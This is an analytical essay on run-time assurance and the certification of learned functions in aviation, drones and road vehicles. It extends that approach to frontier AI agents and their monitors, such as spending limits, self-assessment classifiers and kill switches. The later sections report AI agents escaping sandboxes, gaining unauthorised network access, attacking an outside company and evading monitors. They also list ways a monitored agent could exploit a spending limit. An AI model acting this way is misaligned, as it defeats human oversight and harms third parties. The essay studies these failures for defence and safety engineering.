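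ARP4754A lets an applicant (the company seeking approval) assign lower assurance levels to functions or items that back each other up, provided they are independent. Two functions are independent if their requirements differ enough that one mistaken requirement is unlikely to defeat both. Wheel brakes and reverse thrust, for example, both slow an aircraft, but engineers specify them separately. Two items are independent if their developers worked differently enough that the same error is unlikely to appear in both. Two brake computers programmed by separate teams from one specification can be independent items, but they perform the same function, and an error in the specification would defeat both.

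If only the items are independent, the applicant may lower the items' levels, but the function and its requirements keep the full level. If the functions are independent too, their levels may also drop. The permitted combinations for the two worst classes of failure are these:

| Effect of the failure | No independent backup | Two independent members, first option | Two independent members, second option |
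| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | A | A for one, at least C for the other | B for both |
| Hazardous | B | B for one, at least D for the other | C for both |

The second member needs a higher level than this minimum if its failure alone would be serious enough to require one.

The first option in the top row suits a learned function with a monitor, and Littlewood and Rushby offered a mathematical basis for this rule of thumb. But ARP4754A requires the function to reach level C even behind a level A monitor. ISO 26262 permits ordinary quality management for a function in the same position, and F3269 sets no minimum. A designer could therefore comply with F3269 using an unassured network but not meet ARP4754A.

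SAE published revision B of ARP4754 in December 2023. It keeps the distinction between functions and items but moves the detailed rules for assigning levels to the revised ARP4761A.

### What the applicant has to show

An applicant who claims independence has to support the claim with a common-cause analysis, which ARP4761 divides into three studies. In a zonal analysis, engineers check each aircraft compartment for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. In a particular risks analysis, they trace what events such as a fire, a burst tyre or a bird strike would destroy. A common mode analysis covers causes inside the design, such as a shared power supply, the same type of chip in both computers, or a maintenance error that a mechanic could repeat on both.

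The common mode analysis works from the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. When engineers multiply two probabilities in the tree, they assume the failures are independent, and they have to justify that assumption. For airliners, there is also a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. So if a flight control function and its only monitor share a power supply, the applicant cannot defend the design by showing that the supply almost never fails.

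When the function and the monitor run on the same computer, the applicant also has to show that partitioning keeps them apart. Under DO-178C, the mechanism that enforces the partitions must be assured to at least the level of the most critical software it protects. So a level C network and a level A monitor could share a computer only if the partitioning is assured to level A.

Neural networks make partitioning harder because they move large amounts of data. On a chip with several processor cores, a network on one core can saturate the shared memory connection and slow a monitor on another, even though neither touches the other's data. The applicant has to find such interference and bound the delay. Partitioning also does not remove shared sensors or shared assumptions, so it supports a claim of independence but is not enough to establish one.

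### The FAA's position on monitors

The FAA's roadmap lists run-time assurance as a research topic, not an accepted method. According to the roadmap, engineers already hold a system's output below a preset threshold, and this practice may extend to learned AI. The FAA asks why a guaranteed backup is not in charge all the time, whether engineers designed the monitor's evaluation model correctly, and how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe. None of these questions covers whether the function and its monitor could fail together. The FAA would presumably rely on its existing safety assessment rules for that, since the roadmap's first principle is to use them wherever they are adequate.

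The roadmap also says that every new version of a learned function must go through safety assurance. It asks for methods in proportion to the change, which leaves room for a light review when the monitor does not depend on the network. This is still a stricter starting point than F3269, which aims to allow upgrades with little change to the certification.

For now, the FAA settles each project separately in an issue paper, a document in which it and the applicant agree how a novel design will show compliance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes one for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude, using a compact neural network in place of a slower algorithm. Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved this as a means of compliance.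 The function needed only level D because a pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, which makes the hazard less severe, but Collins got no relief for the network being only one part of a larger system.

The FAA has also paid for research into giving monitors more credit. In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (2020), Peterson, DeVore and colleagues applied both run-time assurance and the conventional process to an imaginary electric aircraft with automatic landing. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another study of run-time assurance and related methods, still recommended developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

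### Should a monitor relieve the function of assurance?

F3269 lacks an independence requirement, but Brat and Pai (2023) propose one in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a NASA report written to inform the FAA. They recommend that whatever makes the monitored system fail must not disable the monitor or the backup. The monitor should be independent "to the extent possible", and developers have to identify and manage the dependencies that remain.

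They disagree with F3269 about the monitored function. In their view, run-time assurance does not remove any assurance obligations on the system it monitors, because the whole aircraft has to be safe and an assured function gives some protection against unforeseen interactions. F3269 warns against using run-time assurance to make up for poor design, but they argue that without assurance objectives for the function, there is no basis for deciding whether its design is poor.

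But an applicant usually turns to run-time assurance because the function cannot meet those obligations. If they all remain, a monitor makes the aircraft safer but does not make it easier to approve. Under ARP4754A's first option, a compromise between the two positions, the function keeps some obligations but fewer than it would have alone.

In its *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, asks regulators to evaluate AI by its role in the overall system and not to regulate the model itself. It also wants AI to face the same safety requirements as conventional systems that carry the same risk. That is a reasonable safety target, but regulators still need a way to tell whether a network meets it, and the evidence they use for conventional systems is missing.

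### A runway network at level A

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical system that keeps a landing aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown to show how far design-time evidence could go for the most critical functions. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report says it is not FAA policy.

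Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed separate subsystems, each with an input filter and a neural network. The filter blocks images unlike those in the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it, and the flight management system combines the three estimates to steer. Steering wrongly, or ceasing to steer, could be catastrophic, so the team assigned the system level A.

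The team bases its case on the Overarching Properties, a framework that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual software standards. The developer has to argue that the specified behaviour is what people want (intent), that the software behaves as specified (correctness), and that anything beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). For innocuity, the team lists the ways the component could fail and assigns a safeguard to each. The team accepts that the network may give a wrong answer to a normal image unlike any it trained on, and that no requirement on the network can prevent this, so a later component has to catch the error.

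The flight management system compares the three estimates and must announce a failure when all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. The study doesn't give the aircraft's speed or the cycle rate, but at 60 metres per second and ten cycles per second, the aircraft would travel 60 metres before the warning. If it were pointing 3 degrees off the centreline, it would drift about 3 metres sideways in that time.

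Comparing the subsystems' estimates cannot reveal an error they share. On the team's test images, the network's average squared error was 15.7 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions. If all three subsystems run this network, darkness makes them all worse at the same time, and three similar wrong estimates would raise no alarm. The team could not tell from these images how often that happens, because every image came from one simulated camera on the right wing.

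The study requires the data used to train the network to be independent of the data used to test it for certification, and a logically separate activity does the testing. This prevents a network from passing merely because it has already learned from the test images. The separation helps protect the evidence about a single network, but it doesn't make three copies of that network fail independently. The team describes its method as primarily design-time assurance, so the monitor supplements the evidence on the network but doesn't replace it.

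### EASA and the coming standard for learned functions

EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA began with projects. In its concept papers, EASA asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. An applicant has to document the data, test on independent data that reflects real operations, and estimate how well the network will handle new inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is also exploring runtime monitors. It expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain how a model works, so a monitor can partly compensate for the lack of explanation.

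EASA limits how much the rest of a system can compensate for a learned component. At first, it will accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and no learned items at level A or B. Applicants also may not lower a network's level simply because it is part of a larger system.

It is not obvious how that last rule fits with ARP4754A. Suppose a network with a level A monitor performs a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Under the first option in ARP4754A, the network could be level C, which EASA would accept. But if EASA treats that assignment as a forbidden reduction, the network stays at level A and EASA rejects it, however good the monitor. The word "simply" leaves room for an applicant to argue that the network's level rests on demonstrated independence, but the applicant would need EASA's agreement early in the project. EASA published its first formal rulemaking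 proposal on AI for consultation in November 2025.

A joint standard could bring the two authorities closer. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324, and they scheduled the first release for mid-2026. The standard covers how developers manage data, train and verify a model, and check that the version on the aircraft's computer still performs like the one they trained. The first release covers only levels C and D because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B.

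The conventional safety assessment stays largely unchanged, so applicants would get credit for a monitor through ARP4754, not the new standard. Together, the two documents would give a possible path for a level C network behind a level A monitor. The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on the development process and covers the finished network too little. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the network's expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes, then show that the deployed system meets them.

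### Has either authority accepted F3269?

Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have formally accepted F3269 for any class of aircraft. ASTM (2021) expected the standard to provide a way to accept functions that had been difficult to certify. In 2020, Cofer described the goal as a standard detailed enough for the FAA to agree that monitors built to it are sufficient. An FAA employee helped with the revision, according to the author list of the paper by Nagarajan and colleagues, but helping to write a standard does not commit the agency to accepting it.

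Formal acceptance leaves a public record. In October 2025 the FAA announced that it had accepted a document from Aerial Vehicle Safety Solutions, a private company, as a means of compliance for small drones that fly over people. Unmanned Airspace reported the announcement in *FAA outlines acceptable means of compliance for small drones flying over people*.

EASA's *Formulation of means of compliance to SpecialCondition Light UAS*, a table of the methods and industry standards it recognises for verifying drone designs, lists standards for containment and flight controls but not F3269. An applicant may still propose F3269, because EASA agrees the methods for each project separately. Either authority could also have accepted it in an individual approval whose details are not public.

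### Drones in Europe: credit for containment

European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) to decide how much evidence a higher-risk drone operation needs. The operator rates the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, which gives a level from I to VI, called the SAIL. At SAIL III, the designer can declare compliance. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* reports that SAIL IV requires a design verification report from EASA. At SAIL V and VI, EASA itself verifies the design claims, including those about containment (keeping the drone inside its permitted volume).

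Regulators give monitors the most credit for containment. When a drone flies next to an area with much higher risk, such as a crowd, EASA requires the designer to show that the probability of leaving the operational volume is acceptable (quoted in sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01*, 2021). SORA 2.0 sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 flight hours. No single failure may take the drone beyond a buffer around the operational volume, and any software whose errors could directly do so must follow a recognised development standard.

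The word "directly" is important for a learned autopilot. If an independent system ends the flight whenever the drone crosses the fence, an error in the network cannot take the drone past the buffer unless that system also fails. On this reading, the software requirement applies to the fence, not the network. The rule gives much the same credit as F3269, but unlike F3269 it also rules out any single failure that defeats both the network and the fence. Designers who depart from EASA's published method for meeting the rule need a design verification report, according to sUAS News' *EASA publishes AMC for “enhanced containment” provisions* (2022).

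EASA also allows designers to test the complete drone. Unmanned Airspace reports that one method for SAIL III requires 3,000 flight hours. If the drone completes them without a serious failure, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that such failures occur less than about once in 1,000 hours. The test covers the network and the monitor together, so they don't need separate estimates. It provides much less evidence about rare situations, and if the network is replaced, it is unclear whether the old hours still count.

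### Drones in the United States

The FAA has approved some drones one type at a time under special airworthiness criteria, such as those for Wing's Hummingbird delivery drone in the Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024). Under an earlier set of criteria (Federal Register, 2022), the FAA counts a "loss of flight" if a parachute brings the drone down outside the operator's designated recovery zone. Under F3269, the same landing could be a success if the drone stayed within its bounds.

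A developer whose network often triggers the parachute would therefore do badly under the FAA's criteria, even if nobody were ever in danger. This gives developers some incentive to improve the network, which F3269 only recommends.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Instead of obtaining a type certificate, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet consensus standards the FAA has accepted, and the FAA could ask for the evidence. This might give F3269 an official role, but it would also make the standard's gaps more serious. In a full certification project, an FAA engineer can ask whether the network and the monitor share a battery. Under a declaration, the manufacturer may never have to address that question unless the accepted standard requires it, and F3269 does not.

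### Road vehicles

American law does not require regulators to approve new cars. The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which mostly set performance tests for things such as brakes and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys vehicles to test, investigates defects and can order recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems.

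No federal standard requires a manufacturer to follow ISO 26262 or UL 4600, or to analyse whether a function and its monitor are independent. NHTSA discussed both documents when it asked for comments on a safety framework in 2020, but they remain voluntary. Before sale, only the company's own engineers and any assessor it chooses to hire review an independence claim. After a crash, NHTSA or a court might examine it. States can add conditions, and California requires permits for testing and deploying driverless cars.

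European countries and many others use type approval, under which an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. A technical service, usually a testing company that the authority has designated, does most of the review. Countries that apply the same United Nations regulation accept each other's approvals.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, requires the manufacturer to explain its safety concept to the technical service, including how the system responds to failures and to situations it handles badly. The technical service then checks the explanation, partly by simulating faults in individual units. Such a test could show that a lidar check still stops the car when the main computer fails, but it would not reveal that fog blinds both the lidar and the cameras. For that, the technical service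 depends on the manufacturer's analysis and on tests in fog.

The assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and in the SOTIF standard for performance limits, so ISO 26262 shapes the review even though the regulation does not require manufacturers to follow it. UL 4600 has no comparable role. In 2022, the European Union extended this kind of review to fully driverless vehicles with Regulation 2022/1426, which also requires a safety management system and reports from vehicles in service.

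The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has since drafted broader rules for automated driving systems and planned a vote for June 2026. The drafts require a safety case, which would bring European approval closer to UL 4600's approach, except that an outside authority would read the case.

### An illustration: one drone, several authorities

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels with a 20-kilogram drone. A neural network steers it using camera images and satellite positions. A separate computer, with its own battery and satellite receiver, compares the drone's position with a geofence. If the drone crosses the trigger threshold, this computer stops the motors and releases a parachute.

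In tests, the network would have flown over the fence once in 200 hours, and the fence system missed 1 in 100 of those attempts. The drone should then escape once in 20,000 hours, which is half the rate SORA 2.0 allows. However, both receivers use the same satellite signals. If interference misleads both and lets the drone escape once in 10,000 hours, the total is 1.5 escapes in 10,000 hours and the drone fails the requirement, even with separate batteries and computers.

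The authorities would probably ask different questions about it.

| Authority and route | Likely questions |
| --- | --- |
| FAA, special criteria for this type | How many hours has the complete drone flown without losing flight or control? How often does the parachute bring it down outside the recovery zone? |
| FAA, Part 108 as proposed | Which accepted standards does the company declare, and can it produce the evidence? |
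| EASA, containment under SORA | Can one failure, including loss of the satellite signal, take the drone beyond the buffer? Which standard did the developers of the fence software follow? |
| EASA, approval at SAIL V or VI | What are the network's functions besides staying inside the fence, and what level do they need? What data did the developers train and test it on? |

EASA's last questions arise because the fence protects only people outside the permitted area. If the network flies the drone into a person near the delivery point, the drone is still in the permitted area, so the monitor detects no violation. The company could add a second monitor for people and obstacles, which brings back the problem of perception, or it could restrict deliveries to places it can keep clear.

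If the company built a delivery van the same way, with a learned driver and a separate checker, it could sell the van in the United States without showing anyone its analysis of shared causes of failure, as long as the van met the federal standards. A European technical service would ask to see how the checker responds when units fail, and would probably test this by disconnecting a few.

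## Applying the approach to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude. Engineers cannot trace these models' behaviour to requirements, just as they cannot for a neural network that steers an aircraft. Unlike that network, a frontier model has no single job and may write software, order supplies and answer medical questions. Companies also run these models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a payment account to carry out a task over many steps.

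### Guarding a model that nobody can verify

In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that a critical component must be almost completely understood, which is infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of them conventionally engineered. The other approach is to make the model itself trustworthy. They concede that developers need some of both approaches, because many guards need AI to perceive their surroundings.

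*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) had already proposed a stricter form of argument for such systems. Each step should be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims together imply the larger one, even if this takes more evidence. For example, a developer can establish that an agent cannot overspend by showing that its payment service refuses anything above the limit and that the agent has no other way to pay. A thousand tests in which the agent never overspent would not imply that it cannot.

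Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states the property the system must have, and a verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The geofence calculation for the delivery drone contains simple versions of all three. Its world model covers speed, delay and braking, its specification is the fence, and its verifier is the arithmetic that places the threshold. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate those effects where feasible, but it need not be a complete model of the world.

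Writers on safety cases are less committed to a particular design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that, before developing or deploying a system, developers should be able to explain why it poses no unacceptable risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds three kinds of argument in this literature: that the model could not cause the harm (inability), that it would not (alignment), and that the measures around it would prevent the harm anyway (control). Run-time assurance supplies control arguments because a spending limit, for example, works the same way whether the model behind it is careless, misled or well behaved.

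*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) proposes the closest equivalent to F3269 for agents. It argues that the surrounding system should enforce safety while an agent runs, partly by blocking risky actions before they do harm, and that evidence should cover the whole sequence of actions, not only the model. From the titles of 28,560 papers at three machine-learning conferences, it estimates that there are 8 to 12 times as many papers on training models to behave as on such enforcement. Titles are a crude guide to what a paper contains, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if many papers were misclassified.

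### Doubts about the transfer

A guarantee is only as good as the world model behind it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe to rely on. Errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when the model updates. Hobbs and colleagues gave the same warning about aircraft, but an aircraft's dynamics are far better known than the effects of an AI model that talks to millions of people.

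Dalrymple and colleagues propose overestimating the danger. This works for a braking calculation, because assuming weaker brakes always errs on the safe side. It is harder to apply to people, because if the world model assumes that every reader will misuse every answer, the specification forbids nearly all answers. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests an alternative in which agents learn world models that engineers can also analyse formally. The agents use these models to detect and correct departures from the specification. The paper cites early results for parts of this approach but presents the whole as a vision.

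A second difficulty, completing the list of hazards, arises before any modelling. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that engineers in safety-critical industries commonly list the hazards first and then argue that they have dealt with each one. The list for an emergency brake is short, but nobody knows how to complete one for a model that users keep putting to new uses.

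OpenAI made a similar concession in September 2026, in its guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI's description of safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of models inside the company or by customers.

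Advocates can answer that each safety case applies only to "a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), so a developer can write one for a model that orders stationery without settling whether the model is safe in every context.

Even a safety case that rests on training needs some such context. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The developer has to defend four claims: that training has nearly reached a stable outcome of this game, that the system then errs in at most a small fraction of cases, that this fraction will not rise in use, and that errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes. If the system errs in 1 in 10,000 cases and makes a million decisions a day, it makes about 100 mistakes daily. The last claim then depends entirely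 on how much damage one mistake, or several in a row, can do, which a limit outside the model can cap.

Whether run-time assurance can supply such a limit depends on the job, and four questions help to decide it:

1. Can engineers state unsafe behaviour as bounds that a program can check?
2. Is there a recovery action that is itself safe?
3. Can engineers assure the monitor without making it a learned component?
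4. Can the model influence the monitor, through shared inputs or through training?

### An agent with a spending limit

Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies. A separate payment service holds the bank credentials, and the agent can only send it requests. The service pays if the supplier is on an approved list and

S + r ≤ L

where *r* is the amount requested, *S* is everything the service has paid in the last 24 hours, and *L* is the limit, say £1,000.

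The bound can be checked because it consists of one addition, one comparison and a list. The recovery is to refuse the payment and leave it for a person, which is safe for stationery. If the agent bought oxygen for a hospital, refusal would be less safe, and the company would need somebody on call to approve urgent orders. The monitor has no learned components and is small enough to make a claim of perfection, in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, credible. The agent controls only the amount and the supplier's name, and the service keeps its own record of *S*.

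Koopman's exercise of imagining a malicious doer still finds mistakes in careless versions of this design:

- Ten requests for £100 arrive together when *S* is £900. If the service checks all ten before it records any, it pays them all and the total reaches £1,900. It has to reserve each amount before it checks the next.
- If the limit resets at midnight, the agent can spend £1,000 just before and £1,000 just after. A rolling 24 hours prevents this.
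- If the limit applies to each agent and the company runs twenty, the real limit is £20,000.
- If the agent orders in yen and also supplies the exchange rate, it controls one of the monitor's inputs.

Engineers can fix each of these with ordinary methods. But the limit still allows foolish purchases, and an agent that wasted its full allowance every day would cost the company £365,000 a year. If the agent can also send email, it could commit the company to a contract without making a payment. The company therefore has to check whether each danger is covered, as with the survey drone that had to avoid both the ground and its fence.

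Network access works in much the same way, with a list of permitted addresses instead of suppliers. Incidents in 2026 showed how the arrangement fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misconfigured test environment at an outside company gave them one. The bound was easy to state, but nobody had assured that it was in place. In a fourth case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so there was no such bound when the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

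Anthropic counts these as failures of both operational security and model behaviour. Both matter to a safety case, but an assured limit is meant to prevent the security failure. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which studies incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, concludes that developers have to demonstrate safety across the whole system that runs an agent, because they cannot infer it from the model or its sandbox (the isolated environment where it works). It also says that people should revise or reject its recommendations if they don't reduce unauthorised actions and the time needed to contain them, or if they make the evaluations useless.

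A frontier model also differs from the functions F3269 was written for, such as a drone's neural network, because it may be able to find faults in its monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that, with the right tools and access, the model can discover unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems. The payment service therefore has to withstand attacks as well as accidents, and its developers have to reassess this for each more capable model, even though the service's calculation has not changed. This weakens the hope of upgrading the function without changing the monitor, though less than it would for a learned monitor, because a small service with few inputs offers little to attack.

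### A model that gives advice

Suppose somebody asks a general-purpose model how much paracetamol to take. A filter could block any answer that recommends more than 4 grams a day, the usual maximum for an adult. It would still allow an answer of 4 grams, which is too much for somebody who is already taking a cold remedy that contains the drug, or for a very light person. The danger depends on facts about the reader that may not appear in the conversation. Even if engineers added a rule for every drug and every illness, those rules would not cover questions on other subjects, such as a lease or a gas boiler.

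Refusing to answer is not always safe either. If the person has already taken too much and asks whether to go to hospital, a refusal could be the worst reply. A fixed message that recommends calling a doctor is better, although it does little to answer a question about the lease. Like the aircraft that stops on a runway, the system has no single action that is safe in every state.

The monitor must also be a learned component, because it has to understand the conversation to judge it. It has to read the whole conversation because, as Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a model may respond well at first and give harmful information only after the user has gradually changed the context. The monitor therefore receives the same text that misleads the model, so the answer to the fourth question is yes.

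A developer can restore the bound by narrowing the system's task. If the system may only quote approved leaflets, a simple program can check that every reply matches a leaflet word for word. But the system can then no longer give open-ended advice, which is most of the reason for using a frontier model.

Without a bound, developers measure how often a learned monitor finds the problem. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method of asking Claude, straight after a reply, to assess the safety of the conversation. The assessment includes the kind of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. It falsely flags 1 per cent of the rest.

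Suppose the stronger classifier would mark 1,000 of a million conversations. Self-assessment flags 780 of those 1,000 and about 9,990 others, so the stronger classifier would have marked only about 7 per cent of the flagged conversations. Self-assessment is useful for choosing what to examine next, which is how Anthropic uses it, but it would be a poor basis for cutting people off. It also comes after the reply, so it can't prevent that reply from doing harm.

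Here the model monitors itself, which is about as far from independence as a design can get. Self-assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation, and Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as the models do. They also report that since June it has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, which is some evidence that it fails differently from those methods, but not that it fails differently from the model being monitored. The 78 per cent figure measures agreement with another classifier, so a harm that both overlook does not lower it.

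### How long it takes to stop an agent

Agents are somewhat easier to supervise than advisers, because their actions leave records and people can halt them. Much of what laboratories now claim monitoring can do concerns agents. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for long-running sessions that can pause the model and ask the user whether to let it continue. After its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that month, OpenAI extended monitoring to more of its research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass concerns to automated investigators. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

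Staff are supposed to receive an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a breach of a critical boundary seems likely, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An incident on 20 September tested this arrangement. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, an agent in training got through a gap in its network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff were confused about whether to end it before somebody did so by hand.

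OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, introduced in November, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

| Stage | 20 September | Targets since August, if staff only just meet them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor raises an alert | 15 minutes | 30 minutes after a concern surfaces |
| Somebody decides to stop | about 2.5 hours after the alert | 30 minutes |
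| The model's output ends | by hand | 35 seconds, with Control Room |

When every delay is counted, as under F3269, the September run continued for about 2 hours 45 minutes, while the targets allow about an hour. The 35-second stop shortens the smallest of these delays. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes about 360 actions in an hour. In the notation of Clark and colleagues, *T* is an hour, and an agent with broad access could reach an enormous set of states in that time.

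Whether an hour is too long depends on the danger. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July attack with its new safeguards. The safeguards alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face in the original attack. An hour would have been soon enough in that case, but too late to stop an agent from deleting a database, which takes seconds. The replay is weak evidence, like Uber's claim about its revised software, because OpenAI improved the safeguards after studying that attack.

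Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists asynchronous monitoring, which examines what a model has already done, separately from blocking interventions such as sandboxes, reviews of proposed code, and classifiers that can stop an action. It also makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats. Only a blocking intervention does the job of an F3269 monitor, which has to act before the system leaves its bounds.

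Control Room resembles a recovery function. Every research job has an identifier, and each time a job requests model output, the computers running the model check with Control Room whether the job may continue. After someone stops a job, all its requests fail. OpenAI put the check there because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs, but all jobs get model output through a few shared routes. If Control Room fails, model output stops. These conventional engineering choices give the stop mechanism some of the independence that the monitors lack.

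CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the 35-second delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, which the company hopes to eliminate, and that the job's own process may keep running after it loses access to the model. Cutting off a research experiment this way is usually harmless, but stopping an agent at work in a live system can be dangerous. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* cites an Amazon coding agent, Kiro, that tried to "delete and recreate" part of a cloud service before a 13-hour disruption, which Amazon blamed on misconfigured access controls. Stopping the agent between the two steps would leave that part deleted, so a proper recovery function would have to finish the job or restore a copy.

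### What the monitors share with the models

OpenAI's monitors are themselves learned. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the version OpenAI published in October. Small classifiers called activation probes look for suspicious patterns inside the model. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating model examines whatever the reviewer flags. Human responders handle the cases that may need intervention.

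OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that passes the probes, which provides evidence about joint failure. If the reviewer finds three real problems in that sample, the probes have probably let through about 60 in all. This is the conditional measurement that a safety argument needs, taken in service rather than in a test. The count misses any problem that fools both the probes and the reviewer. The sample also excludes the training runs of the most capable models and OpenAI's internal coding agents, which skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

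The reviewer may also come from the same model family as the agent. AI News reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal coding agents and called the programme an early pillar of a safety case. Two models with similar training may share errors, as separately written programs did. None of these accounts shows how often the agent and reviewer fail on the same action.

The reviewer depends heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, which makes it harder for people to follow. OpenAI researchers replied that the reporting had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited the technique. OpenAI's own safety overview states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it can sometimes avoid detection when testers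 instruct it to.

A change in the monitor's catch rate would also complicate another of OpenAI's figures. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80, Astra would have 40 flags. But if the monitor caught only 60 per cent of Astra's misbehaviour, those 40 flags would represent about 67 cases, a fall of a third rather than a half. Other OpenAI tests also point to better behaviour, so misbehaviour probably did fall, but the size of the improvement depends on a catch rate that may have changed, as it did in the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues.

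Training is the other way a model can influence its monitor. If automated graders reward reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it then does. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend that graders should not see the reasoning. The company had found that some graders accidentally saw it during the training of recent models, and it published evidence that this had not damaged monitoring. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group outside the company, mostly agreed with the analysis. The guidelines also recommend penalising models that exploit their test environments, which is sensible but only works for exploits that somebody has noticed.

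The laboratories rely mainly on the model for safety, whereas F3269 relies mainly on the monitor. OpenAI calls alignment, meaning the model's own disposition to act as intended, the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI depends more on sandboxes and monitors during training, when it cannot yet rely on alignment, and gives its most capable models no live internet access. Alignment becomes more important as models reach employees and customers.

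Anthropic's Risk Report structures its argument in a way that resembles the rule for joint failure. It claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment in a model is "very unlikely". It then supposes that such misalignment exists, as the rule requires, and claims that the catastrophic consequences are "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If, purely for illustration, the phrases meant 2 per cent and 60 per cent, the remaining risk would be 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. Most of the reassurance comes from the claim that the misalignment is unlikely to exist.

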